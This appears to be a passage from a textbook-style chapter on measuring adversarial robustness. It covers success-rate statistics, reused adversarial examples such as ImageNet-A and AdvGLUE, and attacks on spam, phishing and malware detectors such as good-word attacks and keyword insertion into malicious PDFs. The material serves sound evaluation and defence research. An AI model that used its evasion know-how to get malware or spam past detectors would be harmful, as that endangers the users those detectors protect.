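When two models are tested on the same inputs, a tester can compare them better by looking only at the inputs that just one of them gets right. Under attack, B gets five more inputs right than A. If B alone is right on 105 inputs and A alone on 100, the difference could easily be chance, since 205 coin tosses would typically give a gap of about 14 between heads and tails. But if B alone is right on five inputs and A alone on none, a result that lopsided would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. The tester needs the results for each input to tell these cases apart.

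The simple margin is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. In a study of fraud detectors covered later, one attack succeeded 6 times in 44 and another 82 times in 82. An easy correction for the first is to add two successes and two failures before using the formula. That gives 8 in 48, or 16.7%, with a margin of about 10.5 points, so the true success rate could be from about 6% to 27%.

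For the second, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that 82 trials had proved the attack always works. A better guide is the rule of three, under which something that hasn't happened in n trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. The attack never failed in 82 trials, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 3.7%, and its true success rate as low as about 96%.

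These margins cover only random variation from sampling. They don't account for a weak attack, which can make even a precise figure wrong by much more.

### What a complete report contains

Dong and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them with a defence, against 15 attacks, and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the budget or the number of attack steps. They therefore recommend reporting two curves, one showing results at each budget and the other showing accuracy as the attack takes more steps or sends more queries. The second curve distinguishes a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps from one whose accuracy reaches zero only after 100.

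A complete report contains:

- **The threat model:** including the distance and the budget.
- **The attack:** its name and settings, including the number of steps, restarts or queries.
- **The raw counts:** the number of test inputs, how many the model got right before the attack, and how many it got right both before and after. From these three numbers, a reader can work out the clean error, the adversarial error, the new errors and the attack success rate.
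- **The inputs that were already wrong:** whether the tester attacked them, and how many became right if so.
- **The definition of any success rate:** what counts as a success and which inputs are in the denominator.
- **An ordinary model for comparison:** its clean and adversarial errors on the same inputs, preferably with the same design and training data.
- **The margin of error:** a 95% range for each rate, and the results for each input if the report compares models.
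- **The two curves:** error against budget, and error against the number of steps or queries.

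## Reusing saved adversarial examples

The tester can attack one model, save the altered inputs and test every other model on them, instead of running a new attack on each model.

Reusing saved adversarial examples takes much less computation than generating new ones for each model. PGD with 100 steps and ten starting points needs about 1,000 gradient computations per picture for every model, while a saved picture needs only one ordinary run through each new model. Every model also gets the same test, and testers can use the saved pictures on models whose gradients they can't compute.

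A model's error on a saved set measures how well those examples transfer to it, not its worst-case error. If the set holds one permitted version of every test input, this error is a lower bound on the model's adversarial error, but the bound can be very loose, and looser for some models than for others.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 on 500 photographs, using two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Both networks classified all 500 photographs correctly before the attack.

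| Examples made against | Ordinary network's error | Adversarially trained network's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.6% | 32.2% |

Fresh attacks give an error of 100% on the ordinary network and 32.2% on the adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network is clearly more robust. Reusing the examples from the first row gives the same ranking but makes the adversarially trained network look almost perfect, while reusing those from the second row makes the ordinary network look more robust. In both rows, the network used to generate the examples has the higher error.

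### The introspective classifier

*Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets* (Jin, Lazarow and Tu, 2017) used saved adversarial examples to argue that a new kind of network was more robust. During training, the network generates images that it accepts as a given digit, then trains on them as counterexamples. In one version, this lowered the clean error on MNIST from 0.87% to 0.78%.

To test robustness, the researchers took the test digits that an ordinary baseline network classified correctly and altered them with the fast gradient sign method, using a budget of 0.125. They then repeated the test in the other direction:

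| Examples made against | Fooled that network | Of those, also fooled the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,111 | 3,134 |
| New network | 2,679 | 2,079 |

The researchers reported the first row as a 38.7% reduction in error, which is (5,111 − 3,134) / 5,111. But they selected these 5,111 examples because the baseline gets them all wrong, so no other network could do worse on them. The same calculation on the second row gives the baseline a 22.4% reduction in error compared with the new network, and the two networks can't each be more robust than the other.

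The first row shows that the new network resists many of the baseline's adversarial examples. The researchers would have needed a control to credit the new training method for this, such as a second ordinary network trained from a different random start. If that network had also misclassified about 3,100 of the 5,111 examples, the new method would have made no difference on this test.

The best comparison is between the two counts in the middle column, because each network was tested there against an attack aimed at it. The new network made 2,679 errors and the baseline made 5,111, a reduction of 47.6%, which is larger than the published figure.

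However, the 2,679 is too low, as the 17.9% was in the 2014 study, because borrowed examples fooled the new network more often than the direct attack did. Examples made against the baseline fooled it 3,134 times, and its few dozen clean errors are too few to explain the difference. The new network's adversarial error at this budget is therefore at least about 31%, and the baseline's is at least 51%, but a stronger attack could narrow or reverse the gap between the two networks.

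### Keeping only the successes

Jin and colleagues measured transfer only on the altered digits that had fooled the baseline. They left out roughly 4,800 others, some of which may have fooled the new network.

This kind of selection can make two equally fragile models look very different. Suppose a tester attacks model S on 1,000 inputs and succeeds on 500. Model T gets 250 of the successes and 250 of the failures wrong. Each model is wrong on 500 of the 1,000 altered inputs, but if the tester saves only the successes, S has an error of 100% and T has 50%. Saving the failed attempts too removes this bias, although the set still favours models unlike S.

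Selecting only the pictures a model gets wrong also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures have the wrong label, and a model misclassifies 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. If the model gives the true answer for the 100 mislabelled pictures, the tester counts those as errors too. The set of "errors" then contains 595 pictures, 17% of which are mislabelled. Anyone who builds a test set from a model's failures therefore has to check the labels by hand.

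Some researchers select examples that models get wrong to make a hard test. Two of the best-known such sets are ImageNet-A, for images, and AdvGLUE, for text.

### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs that happened to fool a classifier. Nobody altered the photographs, so they have no perturbation budget and aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here.

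The researchers chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding pairs that are easy to confuse, and downloaded photographs of them from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. Two ResNet-50 networks then classified ten crops of each photograph, and the researchers deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 photographs with the same confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx. Finally, they picked clear pictures by hand.

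The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers kept 80 of those. The whole set has 7,500 photographs.

Ordinary classifiers are usually right on at least 90% of standard ImageNet pictures from these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right and DenseNet-121, a different design, got 2.16%. The best of the models tested, an image transformer called DeiT-base, got 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%.

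The low scores can't come only from similarity to the two filtering networks, since the much older AlexNet got just 1.77%. ImageNet-A also doesn't measure resistance to small deliberate changes. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50.

By 2025, the best models made few errors on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% accuracy for its largest model, which was trained on captioned images and videos, and 90.5% for an earlier model, SigLIP 2. The largest model scored lower on the standard ImageNet test, at 85.4%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet-A has fewer and more distinct classes. The smallest models in the same comparison scored between 45% and 62% on ImageNet-A, so the set is still useful for comparing weaker models.

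Researchers still use this test set. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which studies the robustness of models that link images and text, tests on it and describes it as pictures that standard models fail to classify. That description was true in 2019 but no longer holds for the best models.

### AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar set for language, called AdvGLUE. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English tests. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used 14 attack methods. Some swap words for synonyms or misspell them ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"), some rephrase sentences, and some add distractions such as a random web address. The set also includes human-written trick questions.

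There is no natural ε for text, so checking that the label still holds takes much more work than it does for pictures. For the word swaps and rephrasings, the filter had several stages:

1. Attack three source models: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models.
2. Keep an example only if it fools all three.
3. Discard it if the attack changed more than 15% of the words. For rephrased sentences, keep those closest in meaning to the original.
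4. Show it to five people, and keep it only if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

The filter removed about 90% of the examples. On film reviews, a synonym attack called TextFooler succeeded 95% of the time against the source models, but only 9% after filtering. The unfiltered figure greatly exaggerates the models' weakness, because many of the altered sentences also confused people or no longer had the same meaning. The 9% isn't the true rate either, because the filter also removed valid examples that fooled one source model but not the other two.

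The first scores, averaged over the tasks, were:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |

BERT did worse than random guessing on every task. A model can hardly do that on a neutral test, so the result clearly reflects how the examples were selected. The BERT and RoBERTa in the table are new copies, closely related to the ones the researchers attacked. The three top models come from other families, which may explain part of their lead.

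Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because ELECTRA wasn't a source model and still scored below RoBERTa. BERT also had the lowest score of the six models, 16.33%, on a group of test questions from hand-written templates rather than from attacks on BERT.

Sets like this become less useful as models change. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a later version called AdvGLUE++ adds examples aimed at newer language models. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran more than 50 language models through a set of safety tests that included 576 AdvGLUE prompts and 38,054 AdvGLUE++ prompts. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 models still did poorly on some of these prompts, especially questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

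*Decomposed Trust* (2025) pairs each AdvGLUE++ example with its unaltered original and reports the drop in accuracy between the two, so the model's ordinary mistakes don't count as effects of the attack.

### The normalised transfer rate

A low transfer rate can mean that the saved examples suit the new model badly, or that the new model is hard to fool by any means. The 2026 study of defended models by Wang and colleagues separates the two by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same model:

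normalised transfer rate = transfer success rate / direct success rate

The table shows some of the results at 4/255. FARE and SimCLIP are adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that turns pictures into a form a language model can use. To test them, the researchers asked the language model questions about altered pictures. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Made against | Tested on | Transfer | Direct attack | Normalised |
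|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 32.2% | 1% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% | 14.2% | 10% |
| Robust Swin-B | Robust ViT-B | 13.6% | 42.0% | 32% |
| CLIP | FARE | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0% |
| FARE | SimCLIP | 11.6% | 12.8% | 91% |

The plain rates in the third and fifth rows are similar, but the examples were not equally effective compared with a direct attack. Examples made against Swin-B caused only a third as many errors in ViT-B as a direct attack did. Examples made against FARE caused almost as many errors in SimCLIP as a direct attack did, so a saved set would have been a good substitute for one.

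To calculate the normalised rate, the tester has to attack the new model directly, which is the work a saved set was supposed to avoid. The rate also comes out too high if gradient masking weakens the direct attack. For the introspective classifier, it would exceed 100%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that robust models tend to share weaknesses, even when their designs differ. In one experiment, they put eight different purifiers, which are meant to clean a picture before it reaches the classifier, in front of the same ordinary classifier. PGD examples made against the classifier alone succeeded 16% of the time on average. Examples made by attacking the classifier through a ninth purifier, DDIM, succeeded 79% of the time against the same eight defences. (Their published average of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier.) Depending on which set a tester had saved, the purifiers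 would have seemed either fairly effective or, in most cases, nearly useless.

All eight defences used the same classifier, which the attacker knew completely, and this probably helped the examples transfer. But sharing a classifier the attacker knew wasn't enough by itself. Examples made through a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers, compared with 63.6% for examples made through DDIM.

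### What a success rate leaves out

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between image classifiers on four collections of medical images, including chest X-rays and skin lesions. It covered 3,500 combinations, using seven models, seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

The success rate hardly changed with the budget, even though the largest budget was 16 times the smallest. It stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for transfer between convolutional networks, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transfer between transformers. Across all the combinations, the correlation between the success rate and the Euclidean size of the change was only 0.03. Curl and colleagues conclude that testers should also report the size of the change and how much it damages the picture, which is sensible because an invisible change and an obvious one can have the same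 success rate.

The curve is probably flat for a simpler reason. Many of the attacks' "successes" may be clean errors, which don't depend on the budget. The researchers used models trained on ImageNet and didn't train them further on medical images. They also counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, even if the answer was already wrong, and they don't report clean accuracy. Three of the collections have between five and nine classes, so random guessing would be wrong 80% to 89% of the time. The attacks did have some effect, because convolutional networks had higher error rates under direct attack, at least 93%. But the study is weak evidence that a larger budget doesn't help an attacker.

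### When a saved set is enough

A saved set can prove that a model is fragile. If an example is within the threat model and people agree on its label, any model that gets it wrong has a real weakness.

A saved set is also the right test when the threat model is an attacker who can't query the target and has to prepare examples on another model, because the tester then wants to know how well those examples transfer to the target. The source models should be ones such an attacker could get, including publicly available models with the same type of defence as the target.

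Saved examples also provide an almost free check on a fresh attack, which would have exposed the weak attack on the introspective classifier.

Developers can also keep old failures and rerun them after every update to check that a weakness they fixed hasn't come back. They shouldn't train on the same examples, or the model may simply learn those answers. AdvGLUE guards against this by keeping its main test set secret. Researchers upload their models to a server, which runs the test and returns the scores.

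## Testing spam filters and malware detectors

Only spammers have a reason to disguise their emails, so a tester who attacks a spam filter alters the spam but not the legitimate mail. The adversarial error is then the false negative rate on the altered spam, or the share that the filter passes as legitimate.

A tester who reports a spam filter's false negative rate under attack also has to report its false positive rate, which is the share of unaltered legitimate messages that the filter blocks. A filter that blocks every message has a false negative rate of 0% under any attack, but it also blocks all the legitimate mail.

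### Fixing the false positive rate

Most filters give each message a score and block it if the score is above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam, but also more legitimate mail. Suppose a tester runs one filter at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Legitimate mail blocked | Unaltered spam passed | Altered spam passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| So low that it blocks everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
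| Low | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| High | 0.5% | 10% | 80% |

The same filter could let through 30% or 80% of altered spam, depending on its threshold. To compare two filters fairly, the tester sets each threshold so that both filters block the same share of legitimate mail, say 1%, and then compares their false negative rates on altered spam.

Write s(x) for the score, t for the threshold, x₁ to xₘ for the spam and z₁ to zₖ for the legitimate messages. Then:

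false positive rate = (1/k) · Σⱼ 1{ s(zⱼ) > t }

false negative rate under attack = (1/m) · Σᵢ max over permitted versions x′ of xᵢ of 1{ s(x′) ≤ t }

Only the formula for spam has a "max", because nobody attacks the legitimate messages. An attack therefore can't change the false positive rate while the filter and threshold stay the same. If the developer retrains the filter or moves the threshold, the tester has to measure both rates again.

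The right threshold for blocking a message depends on how bad it is to lose a legitimate one. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* treats blocking a legitimate message as λ times as bad as passing a spam message. If a message has probability p of being spam, blocking it has an expected loss of λ(1 − p) and passing it has an expected loss of p, so blocking is better when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, which is reasonable according to the paper when the sender can repost a blocked message, the threshold is 0.9. With a much stricter λ of 999, it is 0.999.

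Mixing altered and unaltered spam in one test set also hides the effect of an attack. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses a test set of legitimate files, original malware and altered versions of that malware. If a detector caught 96% of the originals and 20% of the altered versions, it would catch 58% of the malware in a set with equal numbers of each. The study avoids this problem by also reporting an evasion rate for the altered files alone.

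### A game between filter and spammer

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter earns 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocks. The spammer earns 20 points for each message that gets through, but loses points for every change. No one can alter legitimate messages.

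These payoffs set the perturbation budget. A spammer won't spend more than 20 points on disguising a message that earns 20, so the limit comes from the spammer's finances and not from what people can see. The researchers tried three price lists:

- **Adding words:** 1 point per word, which allows 20 words.
- **Adding characters:** 0.1 points per character, which allows 200 characters.
- **Swapping synonyms:** 1 point for each word replaced by another with a similar meaning.

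The filter was naive Bayes, a simple and popular design. It weights each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. Because the score is a sum, the spammer can calculate, to any precision, which disguise gets past the filter with the smallest total penalty for its changes. The error counts should therefore be close to the true worst case for each set of penalties, unlike those from attacks on neural networks.

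The test used mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The table gives the results for a penalty of 10 points. The "aware" filter is a version that accounts for the attack.

| Attack | Ordinary filter: spam passed | Ordinary filter: legitimate mail blocked | Aware filter: spam passed | Aware filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 (19.5%) | 2 | – | – |
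| Adding words | 481 (100%) | 2 | 93 (19.3%) | 0 |
| Adding characters | 477 (99.2%) | 2 | 94 (19.5%) | 0 |
| Swapping synonyms | 408 (84.8%) | 2 | 164 (34.1%) | 1 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. Replacing words with synonyms worked less well, probably because most words have few synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues plotted their main results as average points per message, which makes the damage look smaller. When the spammer adds words, the ordinary filter no longer stops any spam, yet its average, calculated from the counts in the table, falls only from about 0.93 to 0.66. Almost all of the remaining points come from legitimate mail, which makes up 83% of the test set.

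For each incoming message, the aware filter calculates which spam messages a spammer would have turned into that message, and counts their probabilities towards the chance that it is spam. It blocked almost no legitimate mail and missed about as much spam as the ordinary filter did without an attack, except when the spammer swapped synonyms.

This is an impressive recovery, but the test favours the filter. The aware filter is given the spammer's exact strategy and the exact penalty for each change the spammer makes, while the spammer still targets the ordinary filter, not knowing it has been replaced. The 19.3% is therefore an error on examples made against a different model, and an attack adapted to the aware filter could well raise it.

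The game then continued over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer used the latest filter's outputs to train a naive Bayes copy of it, then attacked the copy. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but neither side settled on a fixed strategy. When spammers used a word heavily, the filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped the word, which eventually made it useful to them again. The filter's average score swung between two values, so a test in a single round could have measured either one.

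### One spam message and two filters

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, and got opposite results. They added 10 to 400 random words to one short spam message, an advertisement for spyware-removal software. For each number of words, they made 1,000 versions with words from a dictionary and 1,000 with words from a list of common English words.

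CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure", did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

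The false negative rate depends heavily on how the tester counts "unsure" messages. With 50 common words, it is 0% if they count as caught and 98.4% if they count as passed. The right choice depends on what the user's mail program does with unsure messages, so a tester should report the numbers caught, unsure and passed.

Wittel and Wu wondered whether SpamBayes had failed because it had never seen the original advertisement, so they added it to the training data, which helped a little. With 100 common words added to the advertisement, SpamBayes classed 735 versions as legitimate, down from 943, and the rest as unsure.

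The 1,000 versions show how much the choice of random words matters, but they are all versions of one advertisement, so they are little evidence of how either filter would handle other spam. Wittel and Wu also don't report how much legitimate mail the filters blocked, and CRM114, which caught every version, may also have blocked legitimate mail. They chose the words without knowing how each would affect the filters. Common words tended to raise CRM114's spam score, but a spammer who learned which words lower it might have done better.

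### Good words and the Hotmail filters

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured what such a spammer could achieve. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled as spam or legitimate, then tested the filters on 10,000 later messages to different users.

The two filters were naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression). Both add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, while the maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

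Lowd and Meek set the thresholds of both filters so that each blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate would be intolerable in practice, but they attributed part of it to users who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to fool. A filter that blocks less legitimate mail has a higher threshold, so a spammer doesn't have to lower a message's score as far to get under it. At the much lower rates that most users would expect, the filters would probably be even easier to fool.

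Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter was clearly better, with 31% fewer false negatives. Lowd and Meek then counted how many innocent-looking words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts, with no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
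| Send about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Which filter is better depends on the threat model. The maximum entropy filter takes slightly longer to defeat when a spammer can only guess, but it is far weaker when the spammer can open a Hotmail account and see which test messages arrive.

The reason is how the filters weighted words. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that a total of −1 was enough to get the median blocked message through. The most helpful word for a spammer had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, where a single word could therefore supply almost two thirds of the total needed. Such words are hard to guess but easy to find by experiment. Training the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

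The same attack can help a spammer against one filter and backfire against another. Adding random dictionary words to spam had worked against SpamBayes, but against another filter it did not help and even made the messages look more like spam.

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), a companion paper on the same two filters, Lowd and Meek measured robustness as the number of words a spammer has to add or remove to get a message past the filter. They proved that for filters of this type, a spammer who sees only "blocked" or "delivered" can always use a manageable number of test messages to find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. In 1,000 trials per setting, the disguises never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for the maximum entropy filter.

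These medians leave out the trials in which the search never started (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for the maximum entropy filter). Counting those trials as failed attacks would raise both medians. Lowd and Meek think a spammer could probably get the search to start by using a different pair of messages.

### What retraining achieved

Lowd and Meek also measured how much spam a determined spammer could get through. For each filter, they built lists of 1,000 good words, some with a quick search and some with a longer search for the most effective words. They then added words from a list to each spam message, one at a time and at random, until the filter let it through or they had added 100. The figures below are attack success rates:

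| Word list | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Quick search | 62.52% | 99.76% |
| Longer search | 87.22% | 99.94% |

Lowd and Meek don't say how much spam the filters missed before the attack, because labelling errors make that figure unreliable. An example with a made-up figure shows that the maximum entropy filter would still do worse under attack if those misses were counted. Suppose naive Bayes misses 20% of unaltered spam. The maximum entropy filter, with 31% fewer misses, then misses 13.8%. Under the attack with the quick list, naive Bayes misses 20% + 80% × 62.52%, or about 70%, and the maximum entropy filter misses about 99.8%.

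The researchers then retrained both filters on altered spam from half of the test messages and tested them on the other half. The attack almost completely stopped working. Compared with the original filters before any attack, the retrained naive Bayes filter blocked 0.02% more altered spam with the quick list and 1.38% more with the longer one, while the retrained maximum entropy filter blocked 0.30% more with the quick list and 0.15% less with the longer one.

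However, the altered spam in this second test used the same kind of word lists as the spam in the retraining data. Lowd and Meek had built those lists against the original filters, and they report no new search against the retrained ones. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can learn to discount words that spammers have already used, but not how many words a spammer would need after sending another few thousand test messages to the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" developers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

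*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a 2005 study in which Webb and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale, using four filters and around a million messages. The filters were up to 98% accurate on normal email but only 50% to 75% accurate on spam mixed with pieces of legitimate messages.

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed splitting each email into parts and blocking it if any part looks like spam, so that innocent words in one part can't offset an advertisement in another. They found this more robust than judging the email as a whole. They pointed out that a spammer could get around the simplest version, which cuts the email in half, by changing where the words go.

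### Phishing emails reworded by language models

An attacker can also use a language model to rewrite the whole message instead of only adding words to it. Recent studies differ on how well this works. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports that rewording phishing emails with a language model significantly reduced the accuracy of traditional detectors, while detectors that were language models were less affected. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found in *CyberCane* that rewording did not reduce the share of phishing caught by trained detectors, as long as the legitimate mail came from the same source as the mail used to set the threshold. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because accuracy depends on false alarms as well as missed phishing.

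Hakim and colleagues found a much bigger problem with legitimate mail. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of legitimate messages in older public collections. On DataPhish 2025, a recent collection of emails written by people and language models, the same detectors flagged 20.2% to 22.9% of legitimate messages. At those rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get more than 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

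The detectors still separated phishing from legitimate mail and worked well with thresholds chosen on the new mail, so the problem was only in the old thresholds. A false positive rate of 1% therefore applies to a detector on a particular collection of legitimate mail, and a tester should name that collection. The team's own detector, which scores emails by their similarity to known phishing, did better but still flagged 5.4% of the legitimate mail while catching 86.4% of the phishing.

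The same study shows that if a tester splits DataPhish 2025 at random into training and test emails, 96% of the test emails have another version of the same message in the training set, either the original or a rewording. The detector has then trained on nearly the same emails it is tested on, which can make its measured error too low. To prevent this, the tester has to keep each original and all its rewordings on the same side of the split.

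Translation is another way to reword a message. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models as detectors in four languages. Three of the results show why both rates matter:

| Detector and language | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 88.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Bangla | 100% | 30.6% |
| Grok-3, Chinese | 100% | 44.7% |

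Claude Sonnet 4 missed a smaller share of phishing emails in Bangla than in English, but it had also become far more likely to flag any email as phishing. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, in which case a detection rate of 88.9% means that the detector missed one. Even a detector that caught all nine could have a true false negative rate of over 25%. The study reports success rates of 10% to 40% for its various attacks, but newer models have since replaced all three detectors.

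Poor phishing filters, too, can have a low attack success rate. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports results for one attack on five detectors, each tested on 498 messages. The attack's success rate ranged from 44% to 91%. The detector with the lowest rate classified only 47% of the messages correctly before the attack and 26.5% under attack. It got slightly fewer right under attack than a detector against which the attack had a 58% success rate.

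### Malware has to keep working

A tester should count an evasion of a malware detector only if the altered program still runs and does what the original did, whereas an altered spam email only has to remain readable.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built this condition into the attack. They tested detectors of malicious PDF files that count how often about 100 structural keywords appear in a file. Removing a keyword can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add. If x⁰ is the original list of counts and g is the detector's score, the attacker solves:

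minimise g(x) subject to xⱼ ≥ x⁰ⱼ for every keyword j, and Σⱼ (xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ) ≤ d

The researchers varied the budget d, the number of added keywords, from 0 to 50. They used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged over five random splits. For each budget, they reported the false negative rate at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary, missed almost every malicious file after an attacker made 5 to 10 additions to each. A version with a curved boundary took more additions to evade. An attacker without access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector.

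Neural networks seemed much more robust only because their scores barely change far from the boundary, which left a gradient too small to guide the attack. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered files towards known legitimate ones, the search made progress again and far more files evaded detection.

The false positive rate of 0.5% is imprecise because each test set had only about 250 legitimate files, and 0.5% of that is roughly one file. A detector that flags one file in 250 could easily have a true false positive rate of 2%. Testing at very low false positive rates requires thousands of legitimate files, even though the attack doesn't modify them.

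Restricting the attacker to harmless changes works for simple files like these, but for a phone app the tester has to run the altered version. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. For most of the attacks, researchers had checked only that the altered app could be rebuilt, installed or opened, often by hand and on a few samples. An app can pass these checks even if it has lost its malicious function, which often runs in the background. Scano and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated attack success.

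The correction is simple if the tester knows how many of the evading files still work:

working evasion rate = evasion rate × share of evading files that still work

If 90% of altered apps evade a detector but only 60% of those still work, the attack succeeds on only 54%. To check that altered apps still worked, Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone with the same simulated taps. They compared the error logs and the calls that each version made to the operating system. Their altered apps, made with this check, roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on the website VirusTotal.

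Comparing an altered program's behavior with the original's requires a control, because a program may behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and altered program five times in an isolated environment and found that the altered version kept its function in 89% of cases. Some of the other 11% may be ordinary variation. Comparing the original's runs with each other would show how much.

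*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) relies on its tools to make only harmless changes and doesn't verify the modified files. It also selects the files that best evade a detector from 2018, which is much easier to fool than modern ones. None of the tools could evade more advanced detectors within reasonable limits on time and file size. A high evasion rate against the old detector is therefore weak evidence that the files would evade the detectors people use now.

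### The same detector under two attacks

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) shows how much the condition matters. It studies a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image and classifies the image. The detector's developers retrain it every month because malware changes quickly.

The researchers attacked the malware detector, which classifies images made from programs, in two ways. PGD changed the pixels of the image by up to 2/255 or 8/255, so there may be no working program that would produce the altered image. MalGuise, a black-box attack, changed the program itself in ways that should not affect its behaviour. PGD succeeded every time, and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

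When the researchers ran MalGuise against an older detector, MalConv, it succeeded on over 90% of the malware, so the attack was not simply broken. A longer search might still have found more evasions, but the 13% is a better estimate of the danger from a real attacker than the 100%.

To compare detectors fairly, Li and colleagues set every threshold on the same legitimate files and reported results at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They also attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught beforehand, which left a small and easy test set. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, only 54 files from September 2024 qualified.

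Training on one attack did not reliably protect the detector against the other. Versions trained on MalGuise still failed every time under PGD, and versions trained on PGD generally did no better against MalGuise than the undefended detector.

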